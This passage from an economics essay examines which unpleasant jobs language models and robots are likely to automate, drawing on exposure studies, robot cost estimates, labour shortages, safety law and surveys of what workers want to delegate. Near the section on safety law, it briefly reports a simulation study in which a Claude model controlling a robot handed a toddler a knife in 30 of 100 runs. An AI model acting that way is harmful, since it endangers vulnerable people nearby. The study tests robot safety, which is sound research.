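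The adjusted figures help explain the pattern, but the unadjusted ones are a better guide to which jobs AI will automate first. The adjusted figures hold climbing constant, but a roofing firm has to take it into account when deciding whether to automate.

The results for dull work depend on what counts as dull. Yu split the five ratings into two groups. The coefficient between language-model exposure and repetition or machine pacing was −0.10, with an interval that included zero. For lack of discretion, the coefficient was −0.33, with an interval entirely below zero. Yu didn't test whether the difference between the two coefficients could be due to chance.

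A likely reason for the gap is that repetition is common in both offices and factories. A data-entry clerk and a chicken packer both do the same thing all day, but a language model can do only the clerk's job, so these cases partly cancel out. People who set their own tasks and priorities are often managers or professionals, who spend much of the day reading and writing, so discretion and exposure tend to go together. On the AIOE measure, repetition and lack of discretion both went with lower exposure.

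Yu also identified 286 occupations, roughly three-quarters of those with worse-than-median conditions, that had no more than median exposure on either measure. They include construction labourers, heavy truck drivers, nursing assistants, restaurant cooks, landscaping workers and housekeeping cleaners. Together they had 41 million jobs in 2021, 31.6% of employment in the sample, and the typical occupation paid $45,720 a year.

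The size of this group depends on the cutoffs. If it includes only occupations in the worst third for working conditions and the lowest third on both exposure measures, it shrinks to 157 occupations with 20 million jobs.

These occupations are disagreeable in different ways. Construction labourers score far above average for dirty conditions and well above average for danger and dullness. Housekeeping cleaners are in the group because their work is dull. They score below average for dirt, even though they scrub other people's toilets. The ratings cover weather, noise and contaminants, but they don't measure disgust, low status or emotional strain. A content moderator who watches violent videos in a quiet, well-lit office would get favourable scores on most of them. Yu's results are therefore strong evidence about physically unpleasant work but weak evidence about distressing or stigmatised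 work.

### AI use by pay

*Impact of Robots and Artificial Intelligence on Labor and Skill Demand* (Lábaj, Oleš and Procházka, 2024) compared patents with British job descriptions and found that AI exposure rose steadily from the bottom of the income distribution to the top. Robot exposure was concentrated among people in the middle of the income distribution and was highest among the least educated.

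All these measures estimate what technology *could* do. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, combined such estimates with records of what people use Claude for at work. A task counts as covered if a language model could speed it up and the records show enough work-related use for it. Tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely get full weight, and those where Claude only assists get half.

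Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%. Cooks, dishwashers, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics were among the 30% of American workers in occupations with no coverage. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than those with no coverage and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

Yu linked these usage scores to working conditions. The average score was 0.205 in the quarter of occupations with the best conditions, about 17 times the 0.012 average in the quarter with the worst. Much of that gap comes from differences between broad families of work, such as office jobs and construction. Within the same family, the link between conditions and usage was weaker, and it was no longer clearly different from zero when larger occupations were given more weight.

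Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, also used Claude's records and found that people in better-paid jobs were more exposed to AI. After adjusting for other characteristics of workers and jobs, they found that using AI for assistance was associated with higher wages, while having AI do the task itself was associated with lower wages. These correlations don't show that automation cut anyone's pay, but they do suggest that the jobs where AI takes over whole tasks are not mainly the best-paid desk jobs.

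Both studies depend on one company's customers, and programmers are probably overrepresented among them. But a European survey found a similar pattern. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reports that nearly a third of more than 70,000 workers surveyed in 2024 and 2025 used AI chatbots at work, most commonly for writing and translation. Adoption was especially high in office-based sectors.

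### Why language models reached desk work first

Language models learned from an enormous amount of text people had already written, including computer code, contracts, textbooks and customer-service scripts. Much desk work produces this kind of text. There is no comparable record of physical work. Many people have written about cleaning a bathroom, for example, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard to press on the sponge.

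Automating desk work also takes little new equipment. A clerk's documents are already on a computer, so an employer can send them to a language model over the internet. A robot needs a body, sensors and enough space to move safely, and an employer that wants the work done in several places at once has to buy a robot for each.

Mistakes in office work are also often easier to undo than mistakes in physical work. Someone can correct a badly worded email before sending it, but a robot that drops a patient can injure them immediately. Some office mistakes, such as a wrong payment or a leaked medical file, can also do serious harm.

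The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that some tasks adults find hard, such as playing draughts, were easy for computers, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old were hard to reproduce. Pay reflects how scarce a skill is among people. Most people can pick up a wet towel, so the skill earns little extra pay, however hard it is to build into a machine.

Even experts misjudged how far this would limit AI. In 2023, researchers at the Pew Research Center expected AI to have a large effect on operating vehicles, mechanised devices and equipment, but Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found no Claude conversations about that activity in their data. This is partly because people don't operate vehicles through a chatbot, and the records wouldn't include software built into a vehicle.

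### What robots could do by late 2026

Newer robots use general AI models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a model that turns camera images and ordinary-language instructions into movement. It can attempt tasks it hasn't practised, whereas most robots repeat the one task engineers trained them to do. The company recommends the model for directing robots in "volatile, hazardous environments".

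Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that Gemini Robotics 2 could control an entire humanoid robot. Its predecessors had controlled only the upper body, for work at a table. With the new model, the robot could walk over to a watering can, pick it up and put it into a bin on a low shelf.

Version 2.5 followed in November, along with a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. The Unimate also moved metal parts in a car plant in 1961, but it needed every part in a fixed position.

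The companies haven't disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line's normal speed. If the 96% applies to single brackets, a robot that handles 1,000 in a shift will get about 40 wrong. Whether that matters depends on how easily the robot or a worker can spot the errors. Sorting brackets is also more dull than dirty or dangerous.

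The results for cleaning up were less impressive. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西), reports that version 2.5 swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% of attempts, up from none for the model it was compared with. It closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, also up from none. By July, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid with five-fingered hands had tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts. Robot arms with simple grippers did better on the tasks they were given, inserting parts precisely in 90% of attempts.

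A robot that usually succeeds at each step of a job can still often fail at the whole job. Suppose cleaning a hotel room takes 20 steps and a robot completes each one 96% of the time. If failures are independent and it can't try again, it will finish only 44% of rooms without a mistake. At 75% per step, it will finish about one room in 300. Robots can often retry, so real results should be better, but retries take time and can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking a lamp.

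Yu's 286 occupations shouldn't be considered permanently safe from automation, because robots are improving quickly. Neither of Yu's exposure measures covers the full range of robots, and the language-model ratings reflect what such models could do in early 2023. Current evidence suggests that robots will take on moving solid objects in orderly places before most other parts of disagreeable jobs. A hospital could use a robot to bring clean sheets well before it trusted one to wash a frightened patient. Truck driving differs because self-driving systems don't need hands and their makers have spent years training them for one job.

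### Exposure is not replacement

Workers exposed to AI may keep their jobs and finish some tasks faster. Anthropic found that language models could in principle speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but actual use of Claude covered only 33% of them. The usage data came from August and November 2025, so coverage has probably risen since. Legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks can delay adoption. For example, authorising a prescription refill is rated as fully exposed, but Anthropic hadn't seen Claude used for it.

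Unemployment had not clearly risen among the most exposed workers by the March 2026 report either, though the method could detect only a difference of about one percentage point and might have missed a smaller rise. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result. There was no such fall among older workers. Employers may be hiring fewer people instead of dismissing workers, in which case unemployment figures would understate the effect.

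Current AI can do some disagreeable work, because not all of it is physical. In Yu's study, about 77 occupations had both worse-than-median conditions and above-median exposure to language models. Data entry is the clearest office example of dull work. Anthropic estimated that Claude covered 67% of a data-entry keyer's job, most of which is reading documents and typing what they contain. Customer-service representatives, many of whom follow scripts, work evenings and take abuse from angry callers, had the second-highest coverage of any occupation.

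Debt collection consists largely of messages and calls, and many people look down on those who do it. Language models can write the messages and handle many of the calls, though an employer may still want a person to negotiate with someone who can't pay. In content moderation, AI can remove the most obvious violent or sexual material before a person sees it. Human moderators then review the cases the software can't settle, so they may see fewer videos but a higher share of difficult ones.

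## When replacing a worker costs less than paying one

A machine that can do a disagreeable job may still cost more than the person who does it now. To compare them, an employer needs to know what each charges, in effect, for the same amount of work. Automating saves money when

R / Qr < (W + P + I + T + V) / Qh

On the left, R is the machine's yearly cost and Qr is the amount of work it does in a year. The right side is a worker's yearly cost divided by the amount of work that person does (Qh). The worker's cost has five parts: base pay with benefits and payroll taxes (W), the premium for disagreeable work (P), injury insurance and other accident costs (I), turnover (T) and unfilled posts (V).

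Suppose a fish-processing plant employs cleaners at a base cost of $36,000 a year each, plus a premium of $2,000. Injury insurance costs $1,500 per cleaner. Half the cleaners leave each year and replacing one costs $4,000, which adds an average of $2,000 per job. Overtime to cover vacancies adds another $1,000. The total is $42,500, so a robot that does one cleaner's work for $45,000 a year would cost more than the cleaner. If the premium doubled to $4,000, the cleaner would cost $44,500, which is still less than the robot. Because the premium is less than 5% of the total, doubling it raises the robot's break-even cost by less than 5%.

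Base pay is usually a much larger part of total pay than the premium for disagreeable work, so low base pay can easily outweigh the premium. In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx observed that Americans had invented a machine for breaking stones, a highly disagreeable job, but the English didn't use it because the men who broke stones by hand were paid so little.

An employer that pays no premium for bad conditions may still bear their cost through turnover and vacancies. If the fish plant cut its premium to zero, more cleaners would probably leave and more posts would stay empty, so T and V would rise. Hedonic wage studies would miss this cost because they measure only wages. They find little extra pay for disagreeable work, but that doesn't prove that bad conditions cost employers nothing.

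Hiring one more person can also cost much more than that person's pay. Suppose the plant has 20 cleaners and can attract a 21st only by raising everyone's pay by $1,000. The new cleaner costs $43,500 and the raises for the others cost $20,000, so filling the post costs $63,500 a year. The $45,000 robot is cheaper, even though it costs more than any cleaner earns. Using it lets the plant avoid the raise without replacing anyone.

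### The robot's working hours

Estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, traces much of the disagreement to what each estimate includes. The $2 estimate, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers energy, software, network access and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. The bank JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12, and the figures above $35 come from reports from early industrial sites.

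Even with the same costs included, a robot's hourly cost depends on how many hours it works. A $90,000 robot that lasts five years costs $18,000 a year before any running costs. That is $9 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year and $18 if it works 1,000.

The American company Agility Robotics expects its next humanoid robot to cost roughly $400,000 over five years, according to a cost model it has published. That is $40 an hour if the robot works one shift (2,000 hours a year), or $20 an hour if it works two. Agility compares the robot with a worker who costs $30 an hour including benefits and other overheads, so the robot has to work about 2,700 hours a year to break even.

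A 12% premium for heavy work, the top of the range that the wage evidence supports, would raise the worker's cost to at most $33.60 an hour. The robot would then break even at about 2,400 hours instead of 2,700, which is still more than one shift. Adding a second shift would halve the robot's hourly cost, so running the site at night affects the comparison much more than the unpleasantness of the work does. Many people also want extra pay to work at night, which gives a plant that runs around the clock a second reason to prefer the robot.

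These figures assume that the robot works as fast as a person. JPMorgan estimates that about two humanoids are currently needed to match one worker. If that were true of Agility's robot, each one would have to work more than 5,300 hours a year to break even, or nearly 15 hours every day. The company's existing robots had worked only about 65,000 hours in total across nine customer sites, and its 2025 sales were $1.78 million, against an operating loss of $140.2 million. The $400,000 is a manufacturer's forecast, and few customers have tested anything like it.

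### Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) extends this comparison from one robot to nearly all American jobs. It defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. According to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), the definition includes automated car washes and warehouse arms, but not surgical systems that a doctor controls throughout. It therefore covers much more than humanoids, including many machines that do only one thing.

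Anthropic used its Claude models to rate about 19,000 tasks from some 900 occupations. The ratings depend on where a robot can do the task:

- nowhere, even in a highly controlled setting;
- only in a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line;
- in a reasonably orderly place that people also use, such as a warehouse;
- in an unpredictable place, such as a city street.

The researchers then weighted the tasks by how much working time they take and how many people do them. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (Choi [최], 2026) reports that physical tasks make up 46% of all working time, and that robots can do 74% of this physical work in at least one kind of setting. Multiplying the two gives 34% of all working time. But robots can do much of that work only in limited settings. For example, a robot that can move boxes on a purpose-built line may be no use in the back room of a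 shop.

Driving and warehouse jobs were highly exposed to robots, while nursing and general repair jobs were not. The most exposed workers were more likely to be men, to have less education and to earn less. Exposure to language models follows nearly the opposite pattern and is greatest in well-paid desk work. Together, robots and language models could do or help with tasks that take up about 80% of working time.

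Robots can technically do much low-paid physical work, but the low pay makes that work hard to automate profitably. Anthropic estimated the yearly cost of a robot system that does as much work as a person. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (Nakamura [中村], 2026) lists the main costs as buying, installing, maintaining and powering the robot, and paying people to supervise it. Robots were cheaper than people for just 0.3% of job tasks.

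These figures are all estimates rather than workplace measurements. As Nakamura points out, Claude helped to estimate the costs, the working times and what robots can do, and it sometimes inferred a robot's ability from examples of similar work. If Anthropic had overestimated the cost of every robot by a fifth, the correct figure would be about 0.8% instead of 0.3%, according to a calculation Choi reports of what would happen if robots became 20% cheaper. Even then, people would be cheaper for more than 99% of the work.

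The 0.3% also understates how useful robots have been, because Anthropic's calculation covers only work that people still do. Robots have been cheaper than people at spot-welding car bodies for decades, so carmakers pay few people to do it and it adds little to the total. If employers always bought a robot as soon as it became cheaper, the figure would stay close to zero however many robots they bought. It is best read as work that employers could automate profitably now but haven't.

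Even where robots cost more than workers on average, a robot may save money for a warehouse that runs three shifts in a high-wage city, though it would waste money at a small firm elsewhere. This may partly explain why business surveys mentioned by InternetUA suggest that robot use in the United States could nearly double within three years.

### Packers and dishwashers

Packers and dishwashers both do repetitive work for low pay. In Anthropic's study, robots can do 97% of a packer's work and all of a dishwasher's. But using robots costs slightly less than employing a packer and more than three times as much as employing a dishwasher, so warehouses have a stronger financial reason to replace packers than restaurants have to replace dishwashers.

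One likely reason is how many hours a day the equipment would be used. A large warehouse may pack similar boxes around the clock. Restaurants are smaller, and most of their dirty plates arrive around mealtimes, so an expensive robot would sit idle for much of the day. Restaurants also already have dishwashing machines, which do the easily automated part of the job. A worker still scrapes the plates, loads them, puts them away and cleans up, often in a cramped kitchen not designed for a robot.

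Suppose a dishwasher costs a restaurant $35,000 a year. The robots would cost more than three times that, or over $105,000, so automating would save the restaurant money only if the dishwasher's pay rose by more than $70,000. That is at least 16 times as large as a 12% premium, which would be $4,200.

If robot costs fall by 3% a year, they will take about 36 years to fall from three times the dishwasher's cost to the same level. Raising the dishwasher's pay by 12%, the largest plausible premium for heavy work, would bring automation forward by less than four years, to about 32 years from now. If robot costs fell by 10% a year, the same raise would bring it forward by about one year.

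Premiums matter more for jobs like packing, where the two costs are close. If a robot costs 5% more than a worker, a 6% premium is enough to make the robot cheaper. But few tasks seem to have costs this close. Making every worker 25% more expensive would change the comparison as much as making every robot 20% cheaper, and Anthropic's calculation implies that this would raise the share of work that robots do more cheaply only from 0.3% to 0.8%. So even if everyone were paid an extra premium about twice the upper estimate for heavy work, robots would become cheaper for only about one more hour of work in 200.

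Higher pay doesn't guarantee that automation will save money either. Welding is hot, dirty and dangerous, and welders usually earn more than dishwashers. A robot with a camera can weld, but Choi reports that automating the whole job costs about five times as much as employing a welder, because the job also includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking the finished joints. Factories bought robots long ago for welding car bodies that could be brought to them. The remaining welders disproportionately do work that a robot would have to travel to.

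### How quickly the cost could fall

Anthropic estimated that if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10% of job tasks. Forty years of 3% reductions would bring the cost down to about 30% of its present level. If robots have to reach that level, and all their costs fall together, faster reductions would shorten the wait.

| Yearly fall in robot costs | Years until robots are cheaper for 10% of tasks |
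|---|---|
| 3% | 40 |
| 5% | 24 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 5 to 6 |

The 40-year figure therefore depends heavily on an assumption that nobody can check in advance. Anthropic also assumed that wages and the content of jobs would stay fixed. If the cost of employing people rose 1% a year faster than other prices, the figure in the first row of the table would fall from 40 years to about 30.

Better software could matter more than cheaper hardware. If a robot learns to work twice as fast and costs no more to run, its cost per plate or per box halves. Price cuts of 3% a year would take about 23 years to achieve the same reduction. JPMorgan estimates that two humanoids do the work of one person, which suggests there is room for such an improvement. Robots are also gaining new abilities, though slowly. Anthropic found that each year they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously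 couldn't. Anthropic also ran scenarios in which progress accelerates, and Nakamura stresses that today's cost gap may not last.

One reason for caution about the bottom rows of the table is that some costs may not fall with the price of the robot. If supervision, installation and repairs make up 40% of today's cost and never get cheaper, then even if the robot itself were free, using it would cost 40% of what it does now, too much to reach the 30% mark. Faster or more reliable robots could still reach it by doing more work for the same supervision.

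The other reason is that people have been too optimistic about robots for a long time. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects past predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive. In 1983, a Wall Street analyst said that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005, a South Korean minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Those forecasters had no robots that could follow an ordinary spoken instruction, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the next ten years, but they show how easily people confuse a good demonstration with a product that people will pay for.

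The 40-year figure is probably a poor forecast, but it is a useful warning. Costs have to fall by about two-thirds before robots can profitably wash dishes, and a small pay premium for unpleasant work closes very little of that gap.

### Whether scarce labour brings machines

The argument so far assumes that employers respond to costs. One of the best tests of this assumption comes from American farming. Under the Bracero programme, Mexican men came to the United States to do seasonal farm work, much of it exhausting, such as picking crops by hand. The US government ended the programme in December 1964, partly because it hoped that farmers would then have to pay Americans more.

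*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) studied farm wages and employment after the United States excluded almost half a million Mexican farm workers, known as braceros. It measured how much each state had relied on them. If farms had kept growing the same crops in the same way, wages should have risen more in the states that lost the most workers.

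In their 2017 working paper, Clemens and colleagues found results consistent with no effect on farm wages or on the employment of American workers. Noisy data alone wouldn't explain the wage result, because they could also reject the wage rise that theory predicted for farms that didn't change their methods. Farms had adopted machinery that needed fewer workers and switched to different crops.

Processing tomatoes are the best-known example. Engineers and plant breeders in California had already developed a mechanical harvester and a tomato tough enough to survive it, but growers had little use for either while braceros were available. Machines picked almost none of the state's processing tomatoes in the early 1960s and nearly all of them by the end of the decade.

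The Bracero case supports the claim that scarce labour encourages automation, with two qualifications. First, farmers could mechanise quickly because a machine was nearly ready, and where there was no suitable machine, they could grow something else. A shortage of dishwashers might likewise lead restaurants to use disposable plates, or to close, before they bought robots. Second, the workers who remained didn't get the raise the policy was meant to give them. Threatening to leave gives people who do disagreeable work less bargaining power if their employer can use a machine instead.

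Ageing populations provide a broader test. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued that manual production work depends heavily on middle-aged workers, and that industry would therefore buy more robots where such workers became scarce. They compared the number of industrial robots each country installed with the expected rise, between 1990 and 2025, in its ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55.

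Countries that aged faster installed more robots per worker, and ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that if the United States had aged as Germany did, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would have been about a quarter smaller. Robots can't have caused the ageing, because the pattern also held when the researchers predicted each country's age structure from birth rates decades earlier. Within the United States, areas that aged faster were more likely to have firms that specialise in installing robots.

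Ageing may also make heavy work more expensive because older workers dislike it more, as Maestas and colleagues found. But most industrial robots are in factories, particularly those that make cars and electronics, where pay is often good. The study is strong evidence that a shortage of manual workers leads employers to use robots for jobs robots can already do. It is weaker evidence about cleaning, care or restaurant kitchens, which are short of workers in many ageing countries and still have few robots.

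### Safety law as an incentive

Danger can be expensive for an employer even if workers get nothing extra for facing it. In most of the United States, employers have to insure their workers against injury. Insurers charge more for dangerous occupations, usually as an amount per $100 of payroll. At $10 per $100, insuring a worker who earns $40,000 costs $4,000 a year. At 30 cents, a more typical rate for office work, it costs $120. The $3,880 difference is as large as many of the wage premiums economists have looked for.

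Larger employers also pay higher insurance premiums if their workers claim more than others in the same industry. This practice, called *experience rating*, lets a firm that buys a lifting machine recover some of the money through lower premiums if the machine reduces claims. Small firms generally pay closer to the industry average, so preventing an injury saves them less.

Insurers can charge employers only for reported injuries. Many occupational injuries go unreported, so workers and their families pay for much of the harm themselves. The incentive to automate is therefore weakest where workers are too afraid to file a claim, and these workers often can't insist on extra pay for the danger either.

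Safety fines add little to the cost of employing loggers. In 2025, the maximum federal fine for a single serious safety violation in the United States was $16,550. If every logger's death led to one such fine, the expected cost at the 2023 death rate would be about $16 per logger per year. Fines for deliberate or repeated violations can be ten times as high, and an investigation often finds several violations at once, but the total is still small next to the $13,055 premium implied by the government's value of a statistical life.

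Rules about how to do dangerous work can have a much larger effect, because they change the number of people an employer has to pay. When someone enters a hazardous tank or sewer, US regulations generally require an attendant to stay outside throughout. If each person costs $30 an hour, cleaning costs $60 an hour before gas testing and rescue arrangements. A remotely controlled machine at $25 an hour and an operator at $30 would cost less, at $55 in total. Without the rule, the employer could send one person in alone for $30 an hour, and using the machine would cost more.

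The law can also ban the cheap labour that a machine would replace. From 1803, British chimney sweeps could buy long jointed brushes that did the work of climbing boys, but many kept sending children up chimneys because children cost very little. Sweeps widely ignored several laws against this. The practice ended only after an 1875 law required sweeps to have a licence, which gave the police a way to enforce the ban.

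Robots have safety costs too. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models in control of a simulated robot in everyday situations. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so real robots wouldn't make such mistakes nearly as often. But an employer has to insure against rare accidents as well as common ones. A robot that cleans an empty tank at night may reduce injury costs, while one that works among hotel guests or hospital patients could increase them.

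## Which tasks workers want to hand over, and which AI takes

AI could improve a disagreeable job without replacing the worker, by taking the worst tasks and leaving the rest. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) mentions a nurse who found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful. If AI recorded the vital signs, the nurse would keep the job but lose one of its less meaningful tasks.

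Exposure scores can't show whether AI will divide work this way. Yu points out that learning which tasks workers want to get rid of requires asking them.

### What office workers would hand over

Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025). An *AI agent* is software that can carry out a task of several steps by itself, using other programs. The researchers chose only tasks that people can do on a computer, such as expense reports, so the results don't cover manual work such as unblocking drains.

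Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job if it were automated. The average rating was above 3, or "moderately", for 46.1% of tasks. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less.

When people gave a rating of 3 or higher, their most common reason (69% of cases) was that automating the task would free up time for high-value work. Nearly half said the task was repetitive, and about a quarter said it was stressful. People were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was only −0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Some people would evidently give up work they like to save time, or keep work they dislike because they don't trust a machine with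 it.

How pointless a task feels may matter more. Ghia and colleagues had 202 US workers judge 171 computer-based tasks against five statements drawn from the anthropologist David Graeber's writing on "bullshit jobs", such as whether anything important would change if the task went undone. When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, workers' desire for AI to do it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought AI would need less help with such tasks. The tasks rated most pointless included processing loan applications and drafting legal documents, which are plainly useful to the borrower or the client. So workers may be glad to lose tasks that their employers still need done, and these are the most promising tasks to automate.

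### What AI can do, and what investors fund

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI researchers and practitioners how well the agents of early 2025 could do each task. The experts' ratings correlated at only 0.17 with what workers wanted. Stanford (2025) gives monitoring budgets and creating production schedules as examples of tasks that workers wanted to hand over but agents couldn't yet do. Agents have improved a lot since, so the experts' ratings are out of date. The workers' ratings may be less dated, although workers who have since used agents could have changed their minds.

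Workers and experts also disagreed about how much human involvement tasks need. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more than the experts thought necessary, and for about a quarter they wanted less.

To see where investment was going, the researchers used a language model to match tasks to companies backed by Y Combinator, a programme that funds start-ups. Of these matches, 41% were with tasks that workers had little wish to automate. If "little wish" means a rating of 3 or below, that is less than start-ups would have reached by choosing at random, because such tasks made up about 54% of the list. The average number of companies per task didn't differ significantly between tasks workers wanted automated and those they didn't. On this evidence, investors were mostly indifferent to workers' wishes. They favoured software development and business analysis, where workers are highly paid.

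Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, suspected, more worryingly, that AI is aimed at the best parts of office jobs. They used the same 202 workers and 171 tasks as Ghia and colleagues, then had GPT-4o imitate the workers' ratings for 10,131 tasks. They measured the tasks' exposure to AI using patents. People associated the most exposed tasks more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones more with reading emotions, meeting in person and building relationships.

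The paper's title overstates the result. The researchers counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When they used only the ratings from real people, the finding about creativity disappeared, though the findings about happiness and freedom remained. None of the five statements about pointlessness was among the seven that separated exposed tasks from the others, so there is no sign that AI is especially suited to busywork. That fits the weak link Shao and colleagues found between workers' desire to hand over a task and AI's ability to do it.

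### What assembly workers would keep

None of this covers physical work, where the case for relieving workers looks strongest. In *The Future Is Rosie?*, Riek and Irani (2025) set out to refute five common arguments, including the claim that automation targets undesirable jobs. Welfare, Hallowell and colleagues (2019) give some grounds for doubting that claim in *Consider the Human Work Experience When Integrating Robotics in the Workplace*. They interviewed 50 assembly-line workers at a large US factory where people did nearly everything by hand, including fetching parts.

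The workers disliked safety problems, being rushed and repetition. They liked their coworkers' company, variety, solving problems, making their own decisions and building things with their hands. They also liked moving about, which an engineer might easily mistake for a drawback. A robot that delivers parts to each workstation would save walking time and reduce interruptions, but it could also leave a worker standing in one place all day, doing the same thing, with fewer chances to talk to anyone.

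The interviews averaged under nine minutes, and the workers had spent an average of twelve years in manufacturing. Anyone who hated the work had probably left, so the answers are a poor guide to what would attract new recruits. They are still a good guide to what current workers stand to lose. They also fit the finding that people who already do intense physical work put no detectable value on sitting down.

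### What programmers and writers delegate

Programmers have gone furthest in handing tasks to AI, and many can choose which ones. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) describes an earlier survey of 481 programmers by Sergeyuk and colleagues. Respondents most wanted to delegate writing tests and documentation, the tasks they enjoyed least. They were least willing to give up building new features, which they enjoyed most.

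*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. About 64% used agents to offload tedious or repetitive work, but more (80%) used them to finish faster. They gave agents the most independence in testing and documentation and the least in planning, much as the earlier survey would suggest. But the type of task explained only 2% of the variation in how much independence an agent got, while differences between developers explained 28%, so there may be no set of tedious tasks that all programmers would agree to hand over.

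Agents had lightened the workload for 83% of these developers and made coding more enjoyable for 72%. But about a quarter said agents had made coding more enjoyable and their work less satisfying. One explanation is that agents replace one kind of tiring work with another. Some 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. The survey left out anyone who had tried agents and given up, so it probably overstates how much developers like them.

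Mali and colleagues asked 48 people, mostly professional software engineers, to rate the same statements about programming with and without AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I enter a deep focus state | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| I have control over the code's design | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I talk through problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
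| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I switch between tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| I repeat the same type of task many times | 3.15 | 3.23 |

If AI were removing drudgery, repetition (the last row) should have fallen, but surprisingly it didn't. Focus, control and company did fall, and people tend to like these things about work. The overall change was larger among people with at least five years' experience, most of whom had learned to program without AI. The sample is small and the answers rely partly on memory. Someone who now repeats a task with AI may also spend far less time on each repeat, and the table doesn't measure hours saved, which is where much of the relief would be.

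Evidence on writers is more limited. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, workers in arts, design and media gave only 17% of their tasks a rating above 3, and editors were the only occupation that mostly wanted human involvement to remain essential. Some artists and designers were happy for AI to manage projects or do research, as long as it didn't create the content.

*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) surveyed people who were mostly heavy users of AI. They often felt the least ownership of routine email, looking things up and formatting, which they could have done themselves but chose to delegate. In writing, they often disowned text because it didn't sound like them. A personal voice matters little in an email to the gas company, but it may be most of a novelist's job. The large study of writers in *Fabula* (2026) confirmed that they wanted to keep creative control. *TombWriter*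 (2026) cites a study of professional playwrights who felt that what they made with AI was their own, but mostly rejected the tool in the end.

In a survey Anthropic launched in April 2026, people who more often handed whole tasks to Claude were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security and sense of meaning over the next year. Anthropic linked about 9,700 responses to records of how each person used Claude. Just over half of all respondents hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of jobs. But these were regular Claude users, 30% of them in computing, and those who delegate most may do so because they are enthusiastic about AI. Hopes for next year are also weak evidence of what work is like now.

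### Why employers choose differently

When an employer weighs the cost of a machine against the labour it saves, the worker's enjoyment of the task matters only if it affects pay, effort or quitting.

Suppose an AI tool that drafts page layouts would save a design firm $80 a week per designer, after paying for the tool. One designer enjoys drafting enough that she would give up $100 a week to keep doing it. Together, she and the firm would be $20 a week worse off with the tool. If she could easily find equally paid work that involved drafting, the firm would have to offer her about $100 more a week to stay, so it wouldn't buy the tool. If changing jobs would cost her more than $100 a week, the firm could buy the tool, leave her pay unchanged and keep the $80.

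The same problem can keep tedious work from being automated. Suppose software that fills in expense claims costs $10 a week more than the labour it saves, and the designer would give up $30 a week in pay to stop doing the claims. Buying the software would leave the firm and the designer $20 a week better off between them, but the firm won't buy it unless it can pay her less or expects her to stay longer.

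In Rosen's market, where workers move freely, firms would get both decisions roughly right, at least for the marginal worker. But the wage evidence suggests that pay responds weakly to many working conditions, so employers probably undervalue workers' enjoyment. They may also overlook how enjoyment affects effort, which is harder to measure than minutes saved. Welfare and colleagues cite research that oversimplifying a job lowers both satisfaction and performance. At the factory, they found tension between the employer's concern with cost and giving people work they would enjoy.

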